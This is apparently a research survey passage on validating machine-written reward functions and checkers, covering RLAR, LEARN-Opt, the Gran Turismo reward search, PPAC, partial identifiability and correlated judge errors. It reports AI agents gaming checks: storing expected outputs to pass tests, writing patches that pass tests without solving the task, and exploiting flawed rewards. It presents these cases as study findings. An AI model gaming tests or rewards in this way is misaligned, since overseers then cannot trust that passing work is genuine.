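Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation on more complex tasks by the research organisation METR, which found 18 cheats in 789 runs. The judge in that evaluation also missed a sixth of the cheats, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would correctly flag 15 runs and wrongly flag about 35, so roughly 70% of its flags would be false. As with the 1,000 answers, a small error rate produces many false flags because honest runs far outnumber cheats.

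The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid outputs. On these, the agents stored expected outputs in 9 of 27 solutions, compared with 4 of 435 on the sound problems. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that false rejections can encourage cheating as well as slow learning, because when a checker rejects honest solutions, training may reward only those that cheat.

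### RLAR: a reward for each question

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that picks or writes a suitable reward for each question. A GPT-5 agent looks at the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any reward tool in its library fits. If none does, the agent can write a checking program or download a reward model (a model trained to score answers).

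The system examines and runs each new program before adding it to the library. For a downloaded model, it compares the description it wrote with the model's documentation. Like the execution tests for robot rewards, these checks can catch a program that crashes but not one that accepts wrong answers.

The main evaluation measures how well models perform after training. Feng and colleagues trained two models with several kinds of reward and averaged their scores on maths, coding, translation and conversation.

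| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Human-designed rewards | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR had the highest average for both models. But Llama did worse after training on the human-designed rewards than before training, so RLAR's advantage over them on Llama is weak evidence that its rewards are good. GPT-5 also graded the conversations and part of the translation results, and it may miss the same errors as the agent that chose the rewards.

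Some of the scores depend heavily on the answer format. Three versions of Qwen trained with existing reward models scored 0 on a set of school maths problems because they put their answers in the format that a different set required. The instructions specified the format, so this was a mistake, but the zeros are very weak evidence of the models' ability at maths. Qwen scored 32.0% on these problems before training and 93.7% after training with RLAR, and part of that gain may also come from learning the format. The human-designed reward, which only matched the final number, raised the score to 95.3%.

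A second evaluation uses 400 questions, each with four labelled answers. For each question, the agent had to choose one of 50 existing reward models, and succeeded if that model clearly favoured the best answer. GPT-5.1, acting as the agent, succeeded on 90.4% of questions, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model. This shows that the agent is good at choosing reward models, but it doesn't test the programs the agent writes. Removing those programs lowered the maths and coding scores after training, so they were useful overall. Neither evaluation gives the programs' false acceptance or false rejection rates.

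### Which answers do the labels cover?

Many language-model tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, so researchers can run the reward code on thousands of labelled answers before training and measure its error rate. Such error rates are rarely available for robot rewards, which are usually checked by training agents on them or having people rank trajectories.

However, the rates apply only to answers like those in the collection. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests built mainly from model-generated data missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. Such tests will seem more reliable than they are if the labelled answers include only the kinds of mistakes that models make.

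How easily tests can be gamed also depends on the ability of the model giving the answers. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 coding tasks without solving them. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed and behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% on average, with the same tests.

Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a judge that had no reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring the checker's error rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training. The answers at the end will need new labels from a source more reliable than the checker.

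## What can be measured when no human has written a reward?

Most of the checks so far compare generated code with something people made, such as a success test, a ranking of runs, an expert's reward or a set of labelled answers. A new task may have none of these. For example, there is probably no expert reward for making a racing car drift around a whole circuit, and a fitness function for it might be as hard to write as the reward itself.

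Researchers have tried three substitutes for a human-written reward. A language model can write the metrics, a model can compare trained agents and choose the better one, or an algorithm can build a series of policies from bad to good and check whether the reward ranks them in that order. Researchers mostly test these substitutes on tasks that do have a reference, which they hide from the system. This is sensible, but the reference can still affect the result, for example when someone uses it to choose the best of several results. The test then shows less about tasks that have no reference.

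### Metrics written by a language model

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls built to work without a human-written fitness function. Like Eureka, it writes several rewards per round, trains an agent on each and revises the best one, but it uses a different method to decide which is best.

After the first agents have trained, a language model called the planner reads the instruction and a description of the system, reasons about what good behaviour would look like, and proposes a measurement. A second model, the coder, writes one Python function that computes the measurement from recorded states and actions, and another that ranks the candidates by the result. Together, the two functions form an analyser. LEARN-Opt builds three analysers this way, and they choose a candidate by majority vote. The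 same three analysers judge all later rounds.

The metrics in this design are short, fixed programs, so a designer who couldn't write a metric for a task might still be able to read three of them and notice that one is wrong.

Voting can also discard a requirement that a model got right. Suppose the instruction for the cup task says not to spill, and the three analysers measure how often the cup arrives, how quickly it arrives and how much liquid is left in it. The hurried policy wins on the first two measures and the careful policy wins on the third, so the hurried policy wins the vote two to one, although it spills on every run.

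Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt on five simulated tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. They ran the whole search ten times per task with both LEARN-Opt and Eureka. They trained five agents on each final reward, one with the random seed from the search and four with new seeds. The table shows the results for the new seeds. "Average" is the mean over the ten searches, and "best" is the search with the best result.

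| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
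| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

On average, rewards from both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. Eureka had the better average on three tasks and LEARN-Opt on two. When only each system's best search is compared, LEARN-Opt is ahead on three tasks and Eureka on two. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

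Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they identified the best of their ten searches using the measures in the table, which they wrote themselves. Someone without such a measure would need another way to choose among the ten rewards. A vote among the ten finalists might work, but the published figures don't come from one. The best results are also somewhat inflated, because Cardenoso and Caarls used the same four seeds to select the winner and to score it.

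A further experiment shows more clearly how much performance is lost by relying on model-written metrics. Cardenoso and Caarls kept the rest of LEARN-Opt the same but had it choose winners using metrics they had defined themselves. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results also varied much less from one search to the next. It is surprising that the model's metrics did worse on these tasks, because "run forward as fast as possible" and "hover near a fixed position" practically state what to measure. A larger or newer model might write better metrics.

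On the cabinet task, using the human measure hardly changed the average (0.15 to 0.16), so LEARN-Opt's lead over Eureka there probably comes from its other inputs. The instruction is to open the cabinet door, but the measure checks a drawer. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor result to a gap between the instruction and the source code it received. LEARN-Opt needs no source code and received a written description of the environment instead, but Cardenoso and Caarls had prepared that description partly by reading the code.

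Cardenoso and Caarls also used the human measures to decide how many analysers the voting system should have. They took 150 sets of results from three of the tasks and checked how often the vote picked the same winner as those measures. Agreement improved with up to three analysers and fell when each analyser used more metrics. This is evidence that the votes carry some information, but the best settings may be different for a new task.

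### A racing agent chosen by a model's preferences

Metrics are hard to write when the goal is vague. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a team mostly at Sony AI deliberately gave the system a vague instruction ("win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship") and no fitness function during the search.

The results could be compared with GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had developed its reward over a long period.

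Each search has four rounds. GPT-4o first writes ten rewards from the instruction and a documented list of the game's variables. A filter keeps the five that best match earlier preferences, and an agent trains on each. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents. For each pair, it receives video frames and driving data from up to three minutes of racing, cut into 15-second clips, and describes how the two agents differ in each clip. A language model reads all the descriptions and must name a winner. A program turns the ten results into ratings, much as REvolve does with human choices. Finally, one of the researchers watches the top-rated agent and writes comments for the next round.

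The researchers also tried two simpler versions. One writes a single reward per round and trains with it, so the model has nothing to choose between. The other keeps the model's preferences but replaces the researcher's comments with a language model's. The researchers ran each version ten times and trained for longer with the final rewards.

| Version | Agents trained per round | Comments from | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
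|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Single reward | 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An agent is valid if it doesn't spend too long in contact with other cars or off the track. It is better than GT Sophy if it also finishes higher on average in four-lap races that it starts from last place, against 19 of the game's built-in opponents.

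Only the third version works without a person, and it produced three valid agents in ten searches. The difference between 10 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003 in a two-sided exact test). Chance could easily explain the difference between 10 and 8, or between three agents that beat GT Sophy and one. The human comments therefore seem to have mattered more for valid driving than the model's choice among five agents. Results from successive rounds also suggest this, since rewards tended to diverge in quality when no person commented on them.

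Even so, one of the ten closed-loop searches produced an agent that beat GT Sophy without any human comments or human-written fitness function, though a user would have difficulty knowing which one.

### How the expert's reward came back

To decide which agents were valid, the researchers trained five GT Sophy agents with different random seeds and used the highest contact time and the highest off-track time among them as limits. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last. All five GT Sophy agents pass by definition, and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* acknowledges that this favours GT Sophy.

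The researchers thus used the expert's reward in the evaluation but not in the search. Without it, they could still have measured contact time, but they would have had no obvious limit to compare it with. Six seconds of touching other cars during a race might be very clean or very dirty driving in a crowded field, and the instruction gives no way to tell. The counts of 10, 8 and 3 valid agents all depend on a limit that came from agents trained on a human-written reward.

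People also chose the two measures. The researchers added time off the track after they watched agents race and saw some gain places by taking illegal shortcuts. Contact time is only a rough measure of sportsmanship because it counts against an agent even when another car runs into it. One term in GT Sophy's reward, by contrast, is designed to identify which car caused a collision.

Two other tasks in the study come much closer to having no reference. The instructions were to race as fast as possible in reverse, and to race normally while drifting as much as possible. Both tasks also required the agent to obey the rules of motorsport. Nobody had tried either behaviour with reinforcement learning in this game, so there were no earlier agents from which to take limits.

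The researchers ran one search for each task, watched the agents and judged that they did what the instruction asked, but said they couldn't comment on how close the agents were to the best possible driving. They give no table of results for these tasks and no success rate across repeated searches. The full system includes a researcher's comments in every round, so these agents don't show what the model's preferences could achieve alone.

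A program could still measure how much of the lap the car spent going backwards, or count how often its wheels left the track. These measurements would detect a car that turned around and drove forwards. They wouldn't show whether the car could have drifted twice as much, or whether a contact limit taken from normal racing would be fair to a car sliding sideways.

### How good were the model's preferences?

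The researchers also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents from the main experiment. Each person labelled 20 to 30 pairs without knowing the model's choices, and at least two people labelled each pair. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Between people | 78.54% |
| Model with video and driving data, against people | 74.14% |
| Model with driving data only, against people | 71.48% |
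| Model with video only, against people | 62.96% |

The study treats 78.54%, the rate at which two people agreed, as an upper bound for the model. A perfect judge could do better, because two people disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. If every pair has a right answer and people make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each person must be right about 88% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them about 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, the model was right about 82% of the time. When it had only video, as the people did, it was right about 67% of the time.

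Driving data therefore helped the model more than pictures did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* similarly recommends, based on its robot tasks, giving a model judge any quantity that success depends on, such as speed. This is easy if the designer knows which quantities matter.

The filter that chose five of the ten rewards before training was less successful. It ranks rewards by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, using the model's earlier preferences as the reference. The researchers pooled 400 preferences from all their searches and tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two trained agents the model would prefer. It did clearly better than guessing only when it had about 100 preferences or more. A single search collects ten per round, or 40 in total. The filter therefore has no preferences in the first round and only 30 in the last, so it probably did little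 to improve the results. It may need even more than 100, since the 400 test preferences included the ones given to the filter.

### Similarity to the expert's reward

Similarity to GT Sophy's reward was a poor guide to which generated rewards would train the best drivers. Across all the rewards that the full system used for training, the correlation between similarity and finishing position was −0.177. A lower position is better, so the sign suggests that more similar rewards did slightly better, but similarity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in finishing position.

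Shaping alone can make raw correlation low, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses EPIC distance to compare the benchmark's own reward with rewards from four search methods, including the one from the Gran Turismo study. The rank correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's reward and the performance of agents trained on it was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another. Further rounds of search generally improved the agents without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's. The paper computed the distances on transitions from competent policies, so they could miss differences that appear only when an agent behaves badly.

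High similarity between two rewards doesn't guarantee that agents trained on them will behave alike. All 200 rewards that the full Gran Turismo system wrote included terms for collisions, track limits and forward progress, and changing only the weights could make most of them match the best generated reward almost perfectly. The researchers reweighted rewards from two searches that had gone badly, then trained new agents. Performance improved in one case, but in the other the agent finished higher and had more collisions than expected from the reward match.

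### Other systems that use a model's judgment

*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) uses a language model's preferences to adjust the weights in a reward. The model writes the reward code once. As an agent trains, the model ranks some of its runs, and an algorithm changes the weights until the reward ranks those runs as the model did. On a task in which a robot pushes a chair, this raised the peak success rate from 61% to 84%, compared with 35% for an expert's reward.

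The method is described as learning "in the absence of humans", but it still uses the benchmark's success test, and the loop stops once the success rate is high enough. If the two rankings agree but the success rate stays below a threshold, the language model suggests which weights to raise or lower.

Agreement between the two rankings wouldn't be evidence that the reward code includes everything it should, because the language model reads a list of the values that the code computed at the last step instead of watching the runs. If the cup code has no term for spilling, the list won't include spills, so the model can't prefer the clean run on that basis.

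Sadikoglu and colleagues ran a harsher test of learning from preferences alone. They took LAPP, which trains agents partly on a language model's preferences, and removed the human-written reward it normally also uses. The resulting agents had the highest accuracy of six methods on two unusual gaits, a creeping, spider-like walk (54.4%) and a canter (70.8%), but their accuracy on a trot was 0.0%.

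Three vision-language models rated that trot 3.94 out of 5 on average, close to the score for a gait that mostly resembles the one requested. The models rated only posture and limb coordination, while the accuracy measure multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so a zero on any of them gives a total of zero. Still, someone who had only the models' ratings would have thought the trot was fairly good. The problem showed up in the accuracy measure, which people had written for that particular gait.

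The most encouraging result comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which tests two new methods that differ only in how they choose rewards. ERA-U uses a vision-language model's rating of how fully the agent completed the task and never receives the benchmark's score, while ERA-S uses the benchmark's reward. In a ranking over 21 robot tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, although the paper elsewhere lists REvolve, an earlier method with access to the score, as one that ERA-U did not outrank. Leaving aside one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine tasks and ERA-U on three, and they tied on one. Choosing rewards without the benchmark's score therefore made results worse, but not dramatically.

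ERA-U did depend on the reference during development. Its designers started from the Reward Design Agent described in *RDA*, tried 24 variations on four tasks, and used the benchmark's score to decide which to keep. This is a weaker dependence than needing a score for each new task, and the ranking held when the designers left out every task they had used during development. Still, they could find out which kinds of model judgment worked before relying on them.

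### Ranking policies automatically

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires a ranking of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) favors the coefficient over training agents, but in its own evaluation it ranks the trajectories by a known true reward.

Wang, Ou and colleagues designed the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), published at the AAAI conference in 2026, to get a finer ranking from simple preferences. It takes pairs of trajectories that start from the same state, with one in each pair labelled better. The method assumes that all the better trajectories come from one policy, which is the best possible under the unknown true reward, and that all the worse ones come from another.

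The calculation has four steps:

1. From the better trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the expert would go on to earn after taking action a in state s.
2. Train a policy to imitate the worse trajectories. This is the bottom of the ranking.
3. Improve that policy a little at a time by making actions with a high Q more likely, until it behaves like the expert. Save several policies along the way.
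4. Run each saved policy, compute its average return under the reward being tested, and compare the order of the returns with the order in which the policies were saved.

In the third step, the new probability of an action is proportional to the old probability multiplied by exp(A(s, a)/α). Here A is the action's Q minus the average Q of the actions the current policy would choose, and α controls the size of the change.

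The last step compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For K policies without ties, this is 1 − 6D/(K(K² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each policy's two ranks. With five policies, if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, D is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. PPAC is the average correlation over all starting states, and ranges from −1 to 1.

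Wang, Ou and colleagues tested it on DoorKey-8×8, the grid puzzle from earlier sections, and on a simulated runner. They made five rewards for each task, ranging from the true reward to a useless one.

| Reward being tested | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, puzzle | PPAC, runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
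| With a small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| With a large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (puzzle) or random (runner) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranked the rewards in the intended order and correctly treated the shaped reward as equal to the true one. The older coefficient couldn't distinguish the first four. The comparison is a little unfair to the older coefficient, because every pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, and almost any reward that increases with progress will rank such pairs correctly.

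The useless rewards score close to −1, which is odd because a reward with no information should score around 0. In the puzzle, a constant positive reward adds up to more over longer runs, which would give the highest totals to the policies that take longest to reach the goal. That wouldn't explain the runner's scores, because its runs normally all have the same length.

### Is the automatic ranking always right?

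The method depends on each saved policy being better than the one before. Wang, Ou and colleagues state a theorem that each exact update improves the policy from every state, but a small example suggests the theorem is too strong.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe route worth 0.9 points or a narrow doorway where the right move earns 1 point and the wrong move earns nothing. The expert always makes the right move, so Q is 1 for the doorway and 0.9 for the safe route. A poor policy chooses each route half the time and makes the right move in the doorway only 1% of the time, so it earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455 points on average.

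One update with α = 1 raises the chance of choosing the doorway to 52.5% and the chance of the right move to 2.7%. The new average score is 0.475 × 0.9 + 0.525 × 0.027, or about 0.442, which is lower than before. The score falls because the policy has become more likely to choose the expert's route before learning how to use it. Further updates will eventually reach the expert's score of 1, but the early policies are in the wrong order, so a perfect reward would be scored lower for ranking them correctly.

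This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the two experiments. The true reward scored 0.98 on the puzzle, as it would if one ranking in five had a single pair of neighbours swapped. But that check requires the true reward, and in a task without one, a low PPAC could mean that either the reward or the automatic ranking is bad.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers build the ranking. When they replaced the gradual updates on the puzzle with an expert-like policy degraded by random noise, the true reward scored 0.83, while the version with a small unrelated bonus scored 0.91.

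### Does PPAC measure faithfulness to an instruction?

PPAC measures whether a reward agrees with a set of preferred trajectories. The calculation doesn't include the instruction, so the result reflects the instruction only if whoever chose those trajectories was following it. Wang, Ou and colleagues trained agents on the true reward and labelled the fully trained agent's runs as better, so their data satisfied the method's main assumption almost by construction. They didn't test rewards written by a language model or preferences from people.

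The choice of worse trajectories also limits what the score can detect. Suppose the preferred runs for the cup task are careful deliveries and the rejected runs show the agent standing still. The automatic ranking then goes from standing still to walking carefully, and none of the policies in between needs to spill anything. The original cup code gives more reward at each stage, so it scores 1 even though it has no spill penalty. If the rejected runs are instead fast deliveries with spills, the ranking goes from hurrying to taking care, the code gives less reward at each stage, and it scores −1. The researchers acknowledge that a high score is meaningful only for behaviour the trajectories cover.

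The assumption that an expert is available is also hard to meet for a new task, and anyone who already has an agent that does the task perfectly has less need for a new reward. Early in a search, the best run may still be poor, and treating it as ideal would give misleading values of Q.

People could sometimes fill this gap by recording examples. For the drifting task, a skilled player could record some excellent laps and some clumsy ones, and PPAC could then test whether a generated reward sensibly ranks driving between those extremes. The laps would still be a human-made reference, but they would be much easier to produce than a reward function. If none of the clumsy laps included a collision, the score would not show whether the reward penalises hitting other cars.

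## What do these measures miss when there is no reference?

With a spill penalty of 5 points, the cup code ranked trajectories A to D exactly as the designer did, and its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was 1. In a possible fifth trajectory, E, the agent takes a shortcut, knocks into a person, spills nothing and reaches the table after 6 seconds. The code gives E a return of 10 − 3 = 7, more than the 6 it gives the careful walk. If the designer ranks E last, the code gets all four pairs that include E wrong, and its coefficient falls to (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

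Only the sample of runs has changed, not the code or the designer's intent. Without an expert's reward or a test that counts collisions, someone has to think of E or come across it before any score can reflect it.

### Runs that nobody compared

Each comparison in a finite set rules out some reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the ones that remain the "feasible set" in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

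Suppose the arrival bonus and time penalty in the cup task are fixed, while the spill penalty and a collision penalty q can vary. Spill penalties between 4 and 13 rank runs A to D correctly. None of those runs includes a collision, so the feasible set combines every spill penalty in that range with every value of q, including negative values that would reward collisions.

Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that more than one reward fits the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would stay unknown even with unlimited data. Suppose a person compares every pair of complete runs many times, and makes mistakes more often when the two runs are closer in value, at a rate given by a known formula. How often they make mistakes then shows how much better one run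 is than the other. These comparisons determine the reward except for a form of potential-based shaping and the rewards for transitions that no run can reach.

The shaping is harmless, since it doesn't change the best behaviour. The unreachable transitions are harmless only if the agent stays in the same environment. If the simulated kitchen has no people in it, comparing more runs can't determine the collision penalty.

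Perfectly accurate comparisons provide less information, because they give only the order of the runs. Suppose an agent learns a fast walk that takes 4 seconds and spills one time in five. With a spill penalty of 5, its average return is 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, which is higher than the careful walk's return. With a penalty of 12, the average is 5.6, which is lower. Both penalties put runs A to D in the correct order, but they favour different policies. To choose between the penalties, the designer would have to compare the careful walk with a fast walk that has a one-in-five chance of a spill.

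Short clips can hide another difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that in tasks where runs vary in length, rewards that differ by a constant can produce identical preferences but have different best policies. For example, an extra half point per second cancels the cup code's time penalty. It also adds 1 point to every two-second clip, so comparing only such clips can't reveal whether the designer wants the agent to hurry.

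Lazzati and Metelli propose preparing for the worst reward in the feasible set and calculating how bad that case could be. If the designer wants to estimate how much better A is than E, and the spill penalty is fixed at 5, the difference is 6 − (7 − q) = q − 1. If q could be anything from 0 to 20, the difference lies between −1 and 19, and the safest estimate is the midpoint, 9, which could be wrong by 10 points. Learning that the designer prefers A to E reduces the possible error only to 9.5. Learning that the designer also prefers D to E, which requires a q above 13, reduces it to 3.5. So a well-chosen comparison can reveal much more than an obvious one. But this calculation requires someone to have already thought of a collision penalty.

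Training an agent is a more practical way to find E. The designer then needs to know the right reward only for the runs that training leads to, not for every possible run. E has the highest return of the five trajectories, so an agent that trains successfully in a kitchen with people will tend to find it, and anyone who watches enough runs will see the collision.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs independently with probability f in each run, the chance of seeing no faults in 100 runs is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 2.95%. So 100 runs without a fault give an upper limit of about 3% on the fault rate, at 95% confidence. In general, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a fault.

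This limit holds only if the runs are independent and the observer recognises a fault when it happens. If the 100 runs are really ten kitchen layouts, each repeated ten times with nearly the same result, they provide little more information than ten runs, and the limit rises to about 26%. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so even 3,000 clean runs in an empty kitchen are no evidence about collisions.

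### Requirements that nobody stated

The instruction for the cup task mentions spilling but not people. A judge that rates only how well a run follows the instruction could give E full marks, and more videos or repeated ratings wouldn't change that. A metric that a model derives from the task description, as in LEARN-Opt (*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*), has the same limitation.

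A good language model presumably encodes the fact that people dislike being knocked into, so a judge told to look for side effects might well penalise E. But common sense covers only the requirements that most people share. It doesn't include the fact that this designer varnished part of the floor this morning and wants the agent to walk around it.

One solution is for the model to ask the user clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that language models often commit to one interpretation of an incomplete request. Prompting the models to ask questions wasn't enough, because they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

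Models can learn to handle incomplete instructions better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question about 85.6% of incomplete instructions, and decided correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model trained to ask questions about software tasks. It matched GPT-5, reaching 88% of the performance possible with a full specification, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Simulated users answered the questions, and the training favoured questions that a typical user could answer.

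Questions have an advantage over a longer instruction because a designer who would never think to mention people could easily answer "Might anyone be in the way?" But the model still has to come up with the question. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot concentrates its questions on features of the task that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It recovered the true reward faster than standard questioning, both in simulation and in a user study. However, the method starts from a list of which features are uncertain, so an error in that list carries over into the questions. The robot also can't ask about "distance to the nearest person" if that isn't a feature, and the experiments used only tabletop tasks with few relevant features.

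Another approach is to stop treating the stated reward as a complete definition of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about intent. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Formally, the probability of choosing a particular reward is proportional to

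exp(β × average true return of the behaviour it produces there)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer tested the cup code in a kitchen without people, and the agent considers collision penalties of 0, 10 and 20 equally likely beforehand. All three would have led to the same behaviour in that kitchen, so they remain equally likely after the agent sees the code. A cautious agent that meets a person can then score each run by its worst case. The careful walk gets 6 under all three penalties, but E gets 7 − 20 = −13, so the agent walks around the person. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards can differ from the rewards the designer could have written. The agent can therefore consider a collision penalty even though the code has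 no such term.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a robot had to reach a target. The training map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally would drive through lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into a familiar terrain type.

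The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions instead. The method also works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities it considers. Generated code raises a further problem, because the designer didn't choose its numbers. If the designer accepted the code after watching an agent in an empty kitchen, we know only that the behaviour looked good there, which is weaker evidence than a carefully chosen reward would provide.

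### When the code and the metric share a misreading

A metric that a language model writes can confirm a mistake in the reward code if both come from the same misunderstanding. Suppose a model writes rewards for 100 tasks and misreads 10 of the instructions. A checker that accepts all 90 correct rewards and misses 1 of the 10 wrong ones agrees with the code on 91 tasks. A worse checker that also accepts the 90 correct rewards but misses 8 of the wrong ones agrees on 98, so high agreement could be a sign of a poor checker.

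The general formula is in a November 2026 paper. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%, and the maximum is 5%.

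Real models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. This is discouraging because a designer would want an accurate model for both jobs.

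Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Using a checker from a different model family isn't a reliable fix either. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also matters, so a checker from a different family can be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

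Most of this evidence concerns questions with fixed answers. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied something closer to reward code. They collected faulty programs written by five language models and had the same models write tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as its faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them from the task description alone. The researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect, so the difference is more informative than either figure.

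A model should write the metric before it sees any reward code, but this removes only one source of shared error. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) leaves open whether a separate conversation is enough, since two copies of a model still share training data and tend to interpret text in the same way. A faulty description can also mislead any model. The *Eureka* description asked for a closed door to be opened, when the task was to close it. Two unrelated models given that description would probably have written a reward and a metric that agreed perfectly and were both wrong.

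Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Applied to the models' text answers, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both had accepted, depending on the setting. A designer could similarly ask two judges whether run A is better than run B, and separately whether B is better than A. The check can't catch a consistent misreading, because two judges that both wrongly treat an open door as the goal can still give consistent answers.

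A small amount of outside information can help more than another opinion from the same source. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current coding agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests often missed mistakes. Models asked to review finished code were right only 53% of the time. When agents instead learned from an outside check that a request had failed, and had one chance to repair it, the share of completed sequences rose from 51% to 59%. For reward code, a person could provide this check by judging a few runs, without reading the code.

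### When the learner improves

A reward can also look sound because the learner is too weak to exploit it. Suppose 1% of the runs an agent can produce are like E and the rest are like A. A search that tries 10 runs and keeps the one with the highest return will keep a run like E about 10% of the time. If it tries 500, it will keep one like E more than 99% of the time, although the reward code is the same.

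*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation for this. A reward reduces many behaviours to a single number, so some bad behaviour gets the same score as good behaviour. If the bad behaviour is also easier to produce, training favours it. In the cup task, cutting through a person is quicker than walking carefully.

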